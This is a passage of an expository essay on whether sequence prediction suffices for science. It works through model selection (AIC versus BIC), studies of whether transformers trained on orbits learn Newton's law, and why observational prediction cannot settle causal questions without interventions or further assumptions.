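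We still have to decide which laws should get a positive prior weight. Rathmanner and Hutter ask why we should single out "all ravens are black" when "no ravens are black" and "exactly half are black" also look reasonable, and a proportion of 1/π might be too. We can't give every number between 0 and 1 a positive weight, because there are too many for the weights to add up to 1. The universal prior, which weights each model μ by 2^(−K(μ)), gives a positive weight to every proportion that a program can compute. If 1 stands for a black raven, a short program can print the all-black sequence, so the Solomonoff predictor's probability that all further ravens are black approaches 1 as we observe more black ravens.

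No computable predictor can give positive probability to every computable law. Putnam's argument shows that each one loses at least 1 bit per item on some computable sequence, so it must give zero probability to the law that describes that sequence.

Even if the law that all ravens are black has a positive prior, seeing a black raven doesn't always support it. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One possible world has 100 black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. A second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. Suppose we consider the two equally likely, pick a bird at random, and find that it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The effect of an observation on a law depends on how likely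 the rival models make that observation, and a forecaster who just counts black ravens would miss this.

### When a false model predicts better

With noisy data, the true model may not give the best forecasts. Suppose a fertilizer raises a plot's yield by 0.1 kg on average. A grower measures the difference in yield between a fertilized plot and an untreated neighbour for 25 pairs of plots, and wants to predict the difference for the next pair. The differences scatter around 0.1 with a variance of 1.

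In model A, the fertilizer has no effect, so the forecast is zero. In model B, the fertilizer has some effect, and the estimate of it is the average of the 25 differences. Model A is false, and model B includes the truth.

Even someone who knew the effect exactly would have an expected squared error of 1, because of the noise. Model A adds the square of the effect it leaves out, 0.1² = 0.01. Model B adds the expected squared error of its estimate. An average of n independent measurements with a variance of 1 has a variance of 1/n, which here is 0.04. Model A therefore gives better forecasts, even though it is false. The two models are equally good at n = 100, and with 10,000 pairs model B adds only 0.0001. But at any sample size, estimating a small enough real effect adds more error than leaving it out.

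A forecaster can compromise between the models by multiplying the average of the 25 differences by 0.2. This forecast adds only 0.008, which is less than either model adds. A mixture predictor similarly gives forecasts between those of its models. But the best multiplier depends on the size of the effect, which the grower doesn't know.

### Accuracy as the aim of simplicity

Philosophers used to assume that data alone can't settle which kind of curve to fit, since a complicated curve can always fit at least as well as a simple one. They thought the choice had to rest on simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) replied that the data can help us choose, because we can use them to estimate how accurately each kind of curve will predict. In *Simplicity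 in Model Selection*, Norton (2012) calls this "quite a revelation" for philosophers of science, who had treated judgments of simplicity as a matter of deep insight rather than mechanical calculation.

Forster and Sober rely on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. A fitted model looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than it will be on new data. In the fertilizer example, the average of the 25 differences is the forecast with the smallest squared error on those same differences. Its expected squared error on them is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96, compared with 1.04 on new ones. The gap of 2/n arises from one adjustable number, and each further number widens it. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) corrects for this. It selects the model with the lowest value of

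AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and L is the highest probability (or probability density) that the model can give to the data.

Under the rule, the grower selects model B if n times the square of the average difference exceeds 2. On average, this quantity equals 1 plus n times the square of the true effect. For a true effect of 0.1, it averages 2 when n = 100, which is where the two models predict equally well.

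On Forster and Sober's account, a simpler theory can therefore be worth preferring even if it is no more likely to be true. In the example, Model A is certainly false, but a grower with 25 pairs of plots should still use it to forecast.

### AIC and BIC

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a different aim. It looks for the model that is most probable given the data, and approximates this by selecting the lowest value of

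BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The penalty for each adjustable number is now ln n, which grows with the sample size. Half of this is roughly the length a two-part code uses to state a number to a useful precision. The grower selects model B only if n times the squared average exceeds ln n, which is 3.2 for 25 pairs, 4.6 for 100 and 9.2 for 10,000.

If the fertilizer does nothing, AIC still selects model B 16 percent of the time, however large the sample. BIC's rate of this mistake falls from 7 percent with 25 pairs to 3 percent with 100 and 0.2 percent with 10,000. When one of the candidates is true, the probability that BIC selects the simplest true one approaches 1 as the sample grows, a property statisticians call *consistency*.

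But if the effect is 0.1 and the grower has 1,000 pairs, AIC misses the effect 4 percent of the time and BIC misses it 30 percent. The expected extra squared error is about 0.0012 with AIC and about 0.0035 with BIC. BIC's higher threshold makes it less likely to accept an effect that doesn't exist, but it also means BIC needs more data to detect a real one.

Statisticians tried to design a criterion with both strengths, but Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no selection method can fully combine them. The worst-case prediction error of any consistent method shrinks more slowly than the best possible rate, which AIC achieves. Yang also showed that standard Bayesian model averaging does not achieve this rate either.

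The fertilizer example shows why. A method that rejects a nonexistent effect with probability approaching 1 must require stronger and stronger evidence as n grows. Suppose there is a real effect of size c/√n, where c is fixed. This effect shrinks as the sample grows, so the evidence for it never gets much stronger, and once n is large enough, a consistent method will nearly always reject it too. Rejecting it adds c²/n to the expected squared error, while always estimating it adds 1/n. Since c can be as large as we like, the ratio between these errors has no upper limit. With AIC, the added error is at most about 1.7/n, whatever the size of the effect.

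This conflict concerns the worst case at each sample size. As the sample grows, BIC will eventually detect any effect of fixed size. The conflict is also milder when the goal is to minimize total loss over a whole sequence, as it is in sequence prediction. Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij showed in 2012 that a mixture can be both consistent and close to optimal by that measure if it includes forecasters that start with a simple model and later switch to a more complex one.

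### Identifying a rule from its output

Computer scientists have compared prediction and identification directly for sequences without noise, in work that E. Mark Gold began in the 1960s and Lenore and Manuel Blum extended in 1975. *Identification in the limit* requires a computable learner to guess a program after each item and eventually settle on one that generates the whole sequence. *Next-value prediction* requires a computable predictor, which must always give an answer, to be right about all but finitely many items. A class of computable sequences allows next-value prediction exactly when there is a computable list of programs that never get stuck and that together generate every sequence in the class. The class of all repeating sequences is one example. Any such class also allows identification, since the learner can always guess the first program on the list that fits the data. Some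 other classes allow identification but not prediction. One is the class of all computable sequences of whole numbers whose first item is the code number of a program that generates the sequence. A learner can identify any of these sequences by reading its first item. But no predictor works for the whole class, because for every predictor there is a program that prints its own code number and then always prints something other than what the predictor predicts. Identification is easier because a learner only has to name programs, whereas a predictor has to run them and may get stuck. Neither task is possible for the class of all computable sequences.

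### From Kepler to Newton

A program that generates a sequence of observations is a true model of them, but it may leave out much that scientists want to know. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and he could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravitation that also applies to falling objects and tides.

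Newton's case for this law rested on the agreement between separate measurements of the Sun's attraction, as well as on the law's fit to the orbits. If we divide the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun by the square of its period, in units that make the result 1 for the Earth, we get 1.000 for Mars and 1.001 for Jupiter. On Newton's theory, each of these figures is a separate measurement of how strongly the Sun attracts things. A theory with a separate constant for each planet might predict their positions about as well. AIC would penalize it two points for each extra constant, which is how Forster and Sober can explain the value of a unified theory. One objection is that this explanation undervalues the agreement, which is also evidence that the constant measures something real.

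Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network trained only to predict planets' positions would also learn the laws Newton used to explain the orbits Kepler had described. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals as one long sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into items that a network could predict. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next item.

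The network accurately predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen, accounting for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in them (R² above 0.9999). Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that always repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### Testing for Newton's law

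Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalizes from a few examples. They reasoned that a physicist who learned something new about a few orbits would use Newtonian mechanics to extend it to others, and that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should do the same. Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, has four steps:

1. Create 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 examples in which the input is an orbit and the output is a simple function of the planet's Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
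2. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
3. Compare the copies' outputs for new orbits. If the network relies on the Newtonian state, orbits in similar states should get similar outputs from each copy.
4. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input.

The probe only checks whether the network's outputs are similar when the orbits' states are similar under Newtonian mechanics, and different when they aren't. It doesn't score the outputs as right or wrong, because many functions can fit 100 examples. The network did poorly, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

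In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. None was Newton's law, and three did not include the distance between the planet and the star. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true states instead, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the failure was not due to the search program or to a lack of examples.

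They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in the models' training texts. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without identifying those ten numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were also poor. The test covered only five simulated solar systems, and developers have since released stronger models.

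### What the probe can establish

The oracle had an unfair advantage because it was given the planet's mass, which the network could not work out from the positions. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its own mass hardly affects its orbit. In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues reduced this advantage by training a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and giving it two of the correct outputs for each test orbit. The network still did poorly on the probe, and the search again failed to find Newton's law.

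Researchers must specify which model the probe tests for, so it can show that a network doesn't generalize according to Newtonian mechanics, but not what the network uses instead. A poor result also doesn't prove that the network contains no information about forces, since further training on 100 examples might fail to reveal it.

Results from the board game Othello suggest that this distinction matters. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. Over 99 percent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The probe then tested whether the networks treated two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Yet learning to predict moves helped on related tasks. When the researchers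 trained both transformers further to tell which player had more pieces on the board, the one that had already learned to predict moves reached 96 percent accuracy, and the other reached 75 percent. Learning to predict moves must have taught the first transformer something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better probe results tended to do better on such tasks. But they compared only five kinds of network, and the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

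The Othello networks also suggest how prediction can succeed without a full model. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves. To predict the next move, a network needs only the differences between boards that affect that move. Other differences may matter later in the game, but a transformer can use the entire list of moves for each prediction, so it doesn't have to keep track of those differences until then.

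### Changing the design of the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of particular design choices. They tested three changes on a simpler dataset, in which a single planet orbits a stationary star.

When a coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins, the network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin and has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of the numbers in each bin's code that would give the bin's true position. The best sum had an R² of only 0.86, and positions along a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a distorted map. In experiments with simple waves, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data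 for a map of the same quality.

**Noise in training.** A network can take the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so it doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues trace the difference to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the simulated planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network would learn to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried, but the network still did not represent forces precisely.

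**Length of the record.** The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues again looked for weighted sums, this time of the network's internal activity, that matched either the gravitational force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

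The network seems to fit an ellipse to a long record of past positions and continue along it, much as Kepler might have done. When it has only two positions, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton would have.

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. The next position depends on the current position, the velocity and the acceleration due to gravity. For a short time step Δt, this gives approximately

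r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

where r is the position and a is the acceleration. The first two terms are simple arithmetic on the two known positions. The only difficult part is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore calculate something very close to the force, so it is not surprising that Liu and colleagues could find the force inside it.

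Their solution also depends on the simplification that all simulated stars attract planets equally strongly. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied from half to five times the Sun's, and a network can't work out from two positions of a planet how strongly its star pulls on it. It would need a longer record, which is the condition under which Liu and colleagues found ellipses. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. They showed that one can find the force inside a network, but not that the network would use it to generalize to a new task.

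A network can learn Newton's law of gravity if its design includes enough physics. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, whose network recovered the law from orbital data after they had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Liu and colleagues show that much weaker assumptions can lead a network to represent forces, at least in a simple case. But choosing networks by accuracy alone would not have favoured the ones that represented forces. Networks given longer records represented ellipses and predicted better, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

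Ellipses are also a correct model of these data. The simulated planets don't attract one another, so Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law imply exactly the same positions at all times. But only Newton's law describes the force on a planet, so it extends more easily to a planet that has been knocked off course. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would probably predict wrongly after a collision, because most of those positions would belong to the old orbit. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions could recover as soon as both came from the new orbit.

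## Can causes be learned by predicting sequences?

Claim 4 is that someone can predict well without knowing what causes what. Suppose the air pressure is low on 30 percent of days. On those days, a barometer reads low with probability 0.9, and a storm comes with probability 0.8. On all other days, both probabilities are 0.1. The barometer has no effect on the weather, and its errors are independent of storms. Each day, a forecaster sees the reading and then the weather, but never the pressure itself.

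A low reading and a storm occur together with a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.340 |
| High reading | 0.087 | 0.573 | 0.660 |
| Total | 0.310 | 0.690 | 1 |

A low reading therefore raises the probability of a storm from 0.31 to 0.223/0.340, or about 0.66. A high reading lowers it to about 0.13. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the pressure, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.31.

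A false model that leaves out the pressure can reproduce the table exactly. In this model, the needle drops at random on 34 percent of days and its position causes the weather, with a storm probability of 0.66 after a low reading and 0.13 after a high one. The false model and the true one give the same forecast every morning and have the same loss on every sequence of readings and storms. But when the needle is forced low, the false model gives a storm probability of 0.66, and the correct value is 0.31.

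A mixture predictor that contains both models multiplies their weights by the same number each day, so the ratio between the weights never changes. This doesn't matter for forecasting storms, where claim 4 is correct, but it does matter for predicting what moving the needle would do.

### Markov equivalence

Recording more variables helps only in part. Suppose the forecaster also records the pressure. On low-pressure days the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the needle shows, so the reading doesn't improve the forecast once the pressure is known. This is an instance of the *causal Markov condition*: once we know all the direct causes of something, its non-effects give no further information about it (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008, *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*).

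If we draw causal models as graphs, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, three graphs imply this pattern:

- reading ← pressure → storm
- reading → pressure → storm
- storm → pressure → reading

Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. With suitable probabilities, these three fit the data equally well. In the middle graph, pushing the needle down lowers the pressure, and the probability of a storm is again 0.66.

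Passive data can still rule out some graphs. In reading → pressure ← storm, readings and storms would be unrelated if we ignored the pressure, but the table shows that they are related. Such inferences usually also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that independences in the data come from the shape of the graph and not from influences that happen to cancel out. Janzing and Schölkopf report that even then, the data single out one graph in only a few cases. The method they describe also requires a record of every common cause of the variables, which the forecaster who never sees the pressure doesn't have.

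The order of events can rule out causal arrows that point backwards in time, but not a hidden common cause, since that cause may affect a barometer's needle in the morning and the sky in the afternoon.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the barometer problem using *structural causal models*. Each model has hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each recorded variable that computes its value from its causes and the background variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

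Each model then answers questions at three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

- **Seeing.** How probable is a storm, given a low reading?
- **Doing.** How probable is a storm if someone pushes the needle down?
- **Imagining.** There was a storm after someone pushed the needle down. Would it have come anyway?

The *causal hierarchy theorem* applies to models without causal loops that have finitely many recorded variables, each with finitely many values. For almost all of these models, the answers at one layer do not determine all the answers at the layers above. "Almost all" means the exceptions have zero volume in the space of models, so a model drawn from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

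For every causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that gives the same probabilities for all observations but different probabilities for the results of some intervention. If the recorded variables are related, the new model can use one hidden variable to set all of them at once. For example, a model in which readings cause storms could be replaced by one in which a hidden four-sided die, weighted to produce the pairs in the table, determines both the reading and whether there is a storm. If the die sets both, pushing the needle does not affect the chance of a storm.

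In one of their examples, doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of the others. But if everyone took it, only 25 percent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 percent would. The observations make the drug look good because the people who take it were likely to survive anyway.

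The absence of a correlation can mislead too. In another of their examples, there are four equally common types of patient:

- treated, and certain to die
- treated, and certain to survive
- untreated, and certain to survive
- untreated, and certain to die unless treated

Half of the treated patients survive, as do half of the untreated, so the data show no connection between treatment and survival. But treating everyone would raise the survival rate from 50 to 75 percent, because the people it would save are the ones who never get it.

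Bareinboim and colleagues connect the theorem to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out." They also warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible, since many well-known results show how to infer the effects of interventions from observations, given certain assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical analysis.

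Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related theorem that also covers models with infinitely many variables. They conclude that no statistical test could verify assumptions strong enough to support causal inference, and compare this to the no-free-lunch theorems. An important difference is that a forecaster who makes a bad assumption about the next item will eventually have a high loss, while a bad assumption about an intervention that nobody carries out never adds to the loss.

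### The dispute over prediction engines

Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated whether a good enough predictor could get around this problem. The post they were discussing, *LINK*, quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that "in some ways you could say intelligence is all about prediction." Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, replied, "Prediction cannot solve causal problems." His example was a drug whose users die more often than other patients, where the question is whether the drug kills them or helps them.

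Other commenters defended prediction in several ways:

- **Estimate the death rate among people who take the drug.** This gives the wrong answer if doctors reserve the drug for their sickest patients. One defender suggested including each patient's health in the forecast. Shpitser asked what to do when nobody has recorded it, or when other factors matter and we don't know which.
- **Treat "doing" as ordinary conditional probability.** Shpitser answered that wet grass is evidence of rain, but watering the lawn doesn't make it rain. A defender objected that the rain comes before the wet grass, so time order settles the matter. Shpitser then changed the example. If my grass is wet now, my neighbour's grass will probably be wet in an hour, but I can't wet it by hosing mine.
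- **Mark each variable as observed or set by someone.** Conditional probabilities can then express the difference. Shpitser pointed out that Philip Dawid, whose prequential approach Hutter follows, does exactly this, and that the result is still a theory of interventions.
- **Simulate the patients.** A powerful enough predictor could run a simulation of each patient with the drug and another without it. Shpitser replied that such a simulator is already a causal model, and that anyone who has one has finished the science.

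Part of this dispute is about words. Shpitser used "prediction" as people in machine learning commonly do, to mean estimating one variable from others in data of the same kind. One of his opponents used it for anything that produces testable forecasts, including forecasts of what an intervention would do. Under this broader definition, causal models are a kind of prediction model, and Shpitser's slogan is false. But the broader definition doesn't help the forecaster with the barometer, who still has to find out which model is right. On that question, Shpitser's position agrees with the causal hierarchy theorem.

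### Causal simulators in the Solomonoff mixture

The best reply came from a commenter who accepted most of this and asked whether some notion of causality would emerge from the Solomonoff predictor. Some of the programs it averages over simulate air pressure, needles and clouds in detail. These programs gain weight if they predict well, and it seems we could then use them to work out what forcing the needle would do. Shpitser conceded that the prior might supply the missing assumption, but said he had poor intuitions about uncomputable procedures.

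In the barometer example, the mixture contains one program that simulates the pressure and another in which the needle causes storms. Both give every sequence of readings and storms the same probability, so their relative weight depends only on the prior, not on the data. If one program is 10 bits shorter than the other, it starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps that ratio after ten million days.

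The prior need not favour the true model. The pressure model, which is true, requires five probabilities and the false needle model only three, so at 5 bits each the needle model is 10 bits shorter. The order reverses when the true probabilities are round decimals, as they are here, because the pressure model then needs only five digits while the needle model's exact table needs nine, but real probabilities are rarely round.

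It's also unclear what a program implies about interventions. The Solomonoff predictor adds up the weights of programs that give the same output, regardless of how they compute it. To use a program to predict what happens when the needle is forced, someone has to decide which step in the computation represents the needle and overwrite it. A program that only looks up values in the table may have no such step.

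### The algorithmic Markov condition

Janzing and Schölkopf give a reason to think that simplicity could nevertheless point towards the true causes. They start with single objects. If two long texts are nearly identical, we infer that one author copied the other or that both copied a third text, although we have only one example of each. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

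I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Two strings of a million zeros share little information in this sense because each has a very short description, so their similarity needs no causal explanation.

The *algorithmic Markov condition* is the causal Markov condition with this measure in place of statistical dependence. It says that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, information about its non-effects can't shorten the object's own description by more than a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf derive the condition by assuming that a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an additional input, which is unrelated to the other objects' additional inputs.

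They then apply the idea to mechanisms. If X causes Y, they expect the distribution of X and the way Y depends on X to share no information, because nothing has adjusted one to the other. The shortest description of the joint distribution of X and Y then consists of a separate description of each part. They credit this postulate to Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx.

A greenhouse heater can illustrate their main example. Suppose a coin flip turns the heater on or off each day. The temperature is normally distributed around 25 degrees when the heater is on and 15 when it's off, with a spread of 2 degrees. A plot of all the temperatures has two humps. The description is simple if the heater is the cause, because switching it on moves a single hump up by 10 degrees.

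Suppose instead that the temperature determines whether the heater is on. The two humps then have no explanation. The probability that the heater is on, given a temperature y, must also be

½ (1 + tanh(5(y − 20)/4))

This curve has to cross one half at exactly 20 degrees, the midpoint between the humps, and its steepness has to match the humps' width and the distance between them. If we moved the crossing to 23 degrees, the temperatures on days with the heater on would no longer form a normal hump. The two parts of the description share information that the hypothesis doesn't explain, so Janzing and Schölkopf can reject the hypothesis without considering the opposite direction.

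This is an assumption about how mechanisms arise, and it can fail. An engineer who tuned a thermostat to the local climate would produce this kind of match. Janzing and Schölkopf would take the match as a sign of a further causal link, in this case through the engineer. The postulate is also of little use for variables with only two values, such as our readings and storms, because their probabilities take few bits to describe at any reasonable precision. It also refers to a distribution that no one knows completely. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) repeats this objection.

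That paper defends a more practical method with the same motivation. If an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise, the data usually don't fit that form when cause and effect are swapped. The analyst tries both directions and picks the one that fits. The paper reports encouraging results on real data.

None of this gives the Solomonoff predictor a reliable way to identify causes. A program for the reversed greenhouse could store the numbers 15, 25 and 2 and compute the required curve from them. The extra routine would add a fixed number of bits, so the prior would favour the true direction by a fixed factor. That factor depends on the choice of universal machine, and passive data can't increase it.

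### Data from many environments

Bayesian learners face the same limit. Suppose a learner considers only the graphs reading → storm and storm → reading, gives them equal probability, and treats all values of each graph's three probabilities as equally likely. As barometer data accumulate, the odds settle at about 1.05 to 1 (0.34 × 0.66 divided by 0.31 × 0.69) in favour of storm → reading, so more data won't decide between the graphs. The odds are not exactly even because uniform priors on the two graphs' probabilities imply slightly different priors over the joint probabilities of reading and storm. Both graphs are wrong, since the pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

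Each set of unknown probabilities yields only a little evidence about direction. Data from many places, each with its own probabilities, can therefore yield much more. Suppose that low pressure brings storms with the same probabilities everywhere, but that low pressure occurs on 30 percent of days inland and 60 percent on the coast. A forecaster who arrives at the coast with a model in which pressure causes storms has to relearn one number. If the model has storms causing low pressure, all three numbers change:

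| | Inland | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a storm | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Low pressure, given a storm | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Low pressure, given no storm | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Learning each probability from 100 days of data adds about 3 bits to the total loss. The model with the wrong causal direction therefore has several extra bits of loss in each new region, and a mixture of the two models would eventually give more weight to the right one.

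*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. It begins with *exchangeable* sequences, whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the items. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities for any infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s are a mixture of those for coins with different biases, like the mixture behind Laplace's rule.

The causal version concerns an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs (Xₙ, Yₙ). Suppose that, once we know the first n values of X, the first n values of Y tell us nothing more about the next X. The sequence is then a mixture in which one hidden quantity θ governs X, another quantity ψ governs how Y depends on X, and θ and ψ are statistically independent:

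P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here μ and ν are the distributions of θ and ψ, and the product runs over all N pairs. Guo and colleagues see this as a statistical form of the principle that knowing one causal mechanism gives no information about the others. Janzing and Schölkopf expressed the same principle in terms of program length.

The two causal directions now imply different predictions. Suppose we have two patients from each of many hospitals, and the hospitals differ in how common a symptom is and in how their doctors diagnose it. If symptoms cause diagnoses, then once we know a patient's own symptom, the other patient's symptom doesn't help us predict her diagnosis. If diagnoses caused symptoms, the other patient's symptom would help, because it would be evidence of how common the diagnosis was in that hospital.

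Guo and colleagues simulated up to 4,000 environments with two observations from each, and repeated every experiment 100 times. With enough environments, their test found the correct direction every time. To recover whole graphs, they generated 10,000 environments for three variables and 100,000 for four, so the method in this form needs data from many environments.

Their proof assumes faithfulness, real variation between environments and no hidden common causes. If every environment had the same probabilities, the old ambiguity would return. If the data included barometer readings from many regions but not the pressure, both causal directions would fail the test. A forecaster might then suspect a hidden common cause, but the test can't distinguish among the models that contain one. The result still qualifies Shpitser's slogan, because in favourable conditions a passive predictor's forecasts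 contain evidence about causes. That evidence depends on the assumption that mechanisms vary independently.

### Recording randomized actions

A defender of the Solomonoff predictor could object that its sequence should contain everything anyone observes, including people tapping on barometers. This is fair, but the defender then concedes Shpitser's point, because the information about forced needles would come from forced needles in the data.

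Suppose an assistant pushes the needle down on some days, chosen by coin flip, and the record shows which days these were. "What happens if we force the needle?" then becomes a question about the next item after the entry "forced". On those days, the true model gives a storm a probability of 0.31, and the model in which readings cause storms gives it 0.66. Their losses now differ by an average of 0.36 bits per forced day. If the false model started with 1,024 times the weight of the true one, their weights would be equal after about 28 forced days on average, and after another 28 the true model would have 1,000 times the weight of the false one.

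The coin flip is essential because it has no connection with the weather, so the observed frequency of storms on forced days approaches the probability of a storm under do(reading = low). If the assistant instead pushed the needle down only when the sky looked dark, storms might follow on 80 percent of forced days. A predictor would learn that number and forecast well for as long as the assistant kept the habit, but the number wouldn't measure the effect of the push. *3 layer causal hierarchy* lists randomized trials as one of two ways to estimate probabilities under do(). The other is to calculate them from a causal network, which requires already having the network.

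Randomized trials turn many causal questions into sequence prediction. The action is the input and the outcome is the label, in the terms used earlier for classification. The predictor does not need to start with the true causal model, but someone has to choose actions at random, carry them out and record them as actions.

Even a perfect trial leaves the questions about imagining open. Suppose half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. If a treated patient dies, the treatment caused the death under the second hypothesis but not under the first. No further trial of this kind can show which hypothesis is true, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

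### Bayesian causal induction

In a 2005 paper, the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum used a mixture over causal graphs to explain how people judge causes from small samples. They compared a graph in which a possible cause affects an outcome with one in which it doesn't. For each graph, they averaged the probability of the data over all possible strengths of the causes. The ratio of the two averages measures how strongly the data support a causal link.

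A simplified version works for the barometer. Suppose a coin decides whether an assistant forces the needle low or high, and that over 20 days each happens ten times. If the needle has an effect, storms have one unknown probability after forced low readings and another after forced high ones. If it has none, a single unknown probability covers all 20 days. Treating all values of these probabilities as equally likely gives:

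| Storms after low readings | Storms after high readings | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 18 to 1 for an effect |
| 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 to 1 against an effect |

The evidence against an effect is weak because a small effect would have produced similar numbers. If we start with even odds on the causal graphs and multiply by the probability each graph gave the data, we have a mixture predictor whose models are those graphs.

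Griffiths and Tenenbaum later added that people rarely start with even odds, because they have background theories about which kinds of things can affect which others, and how. Someone who knows what a barometer needle is made of would give the first graph a tiny prior weight, so evidence favouring it by 18 to 1 wouldn't persuade them. Such theories help people learn from a few examples. They also bring causal assumptions into the calculation, which the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect whenever the data are purely observational.

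### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A predictor that begins to act can also go wrong by treating its own choices like any other data. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in each box equally often. An expert knows where it is and always opens that box. A predictor learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

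As a predictor, it can't be improved. It gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has chosen, predicts the prize with certainty and is always right. Now suppose it has to imitate the expert by choosing a box according to its own forecast. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the informed expert had made it, and again predicts the prize with certainty, but half the time the box contains the frog.

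The mistake occurs because the hidden location of the prize determined the expert's choice but not the imitator's. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. We can infer θ from the expert's choice, so P(θ = a | a) = 1, but we can infer nothing about θ from the imitator's choice, so P(θ = a | do(a)) = ½, and the correct forecast of a prize is also ½.

We need the causal structure to know which formula to use. Suppose a host puts the prize in whichever box the player opens. The recordings would be the same, with each box opened half the time and a prize every time, but the imitator's certainty that it will find a prize would now be justified.

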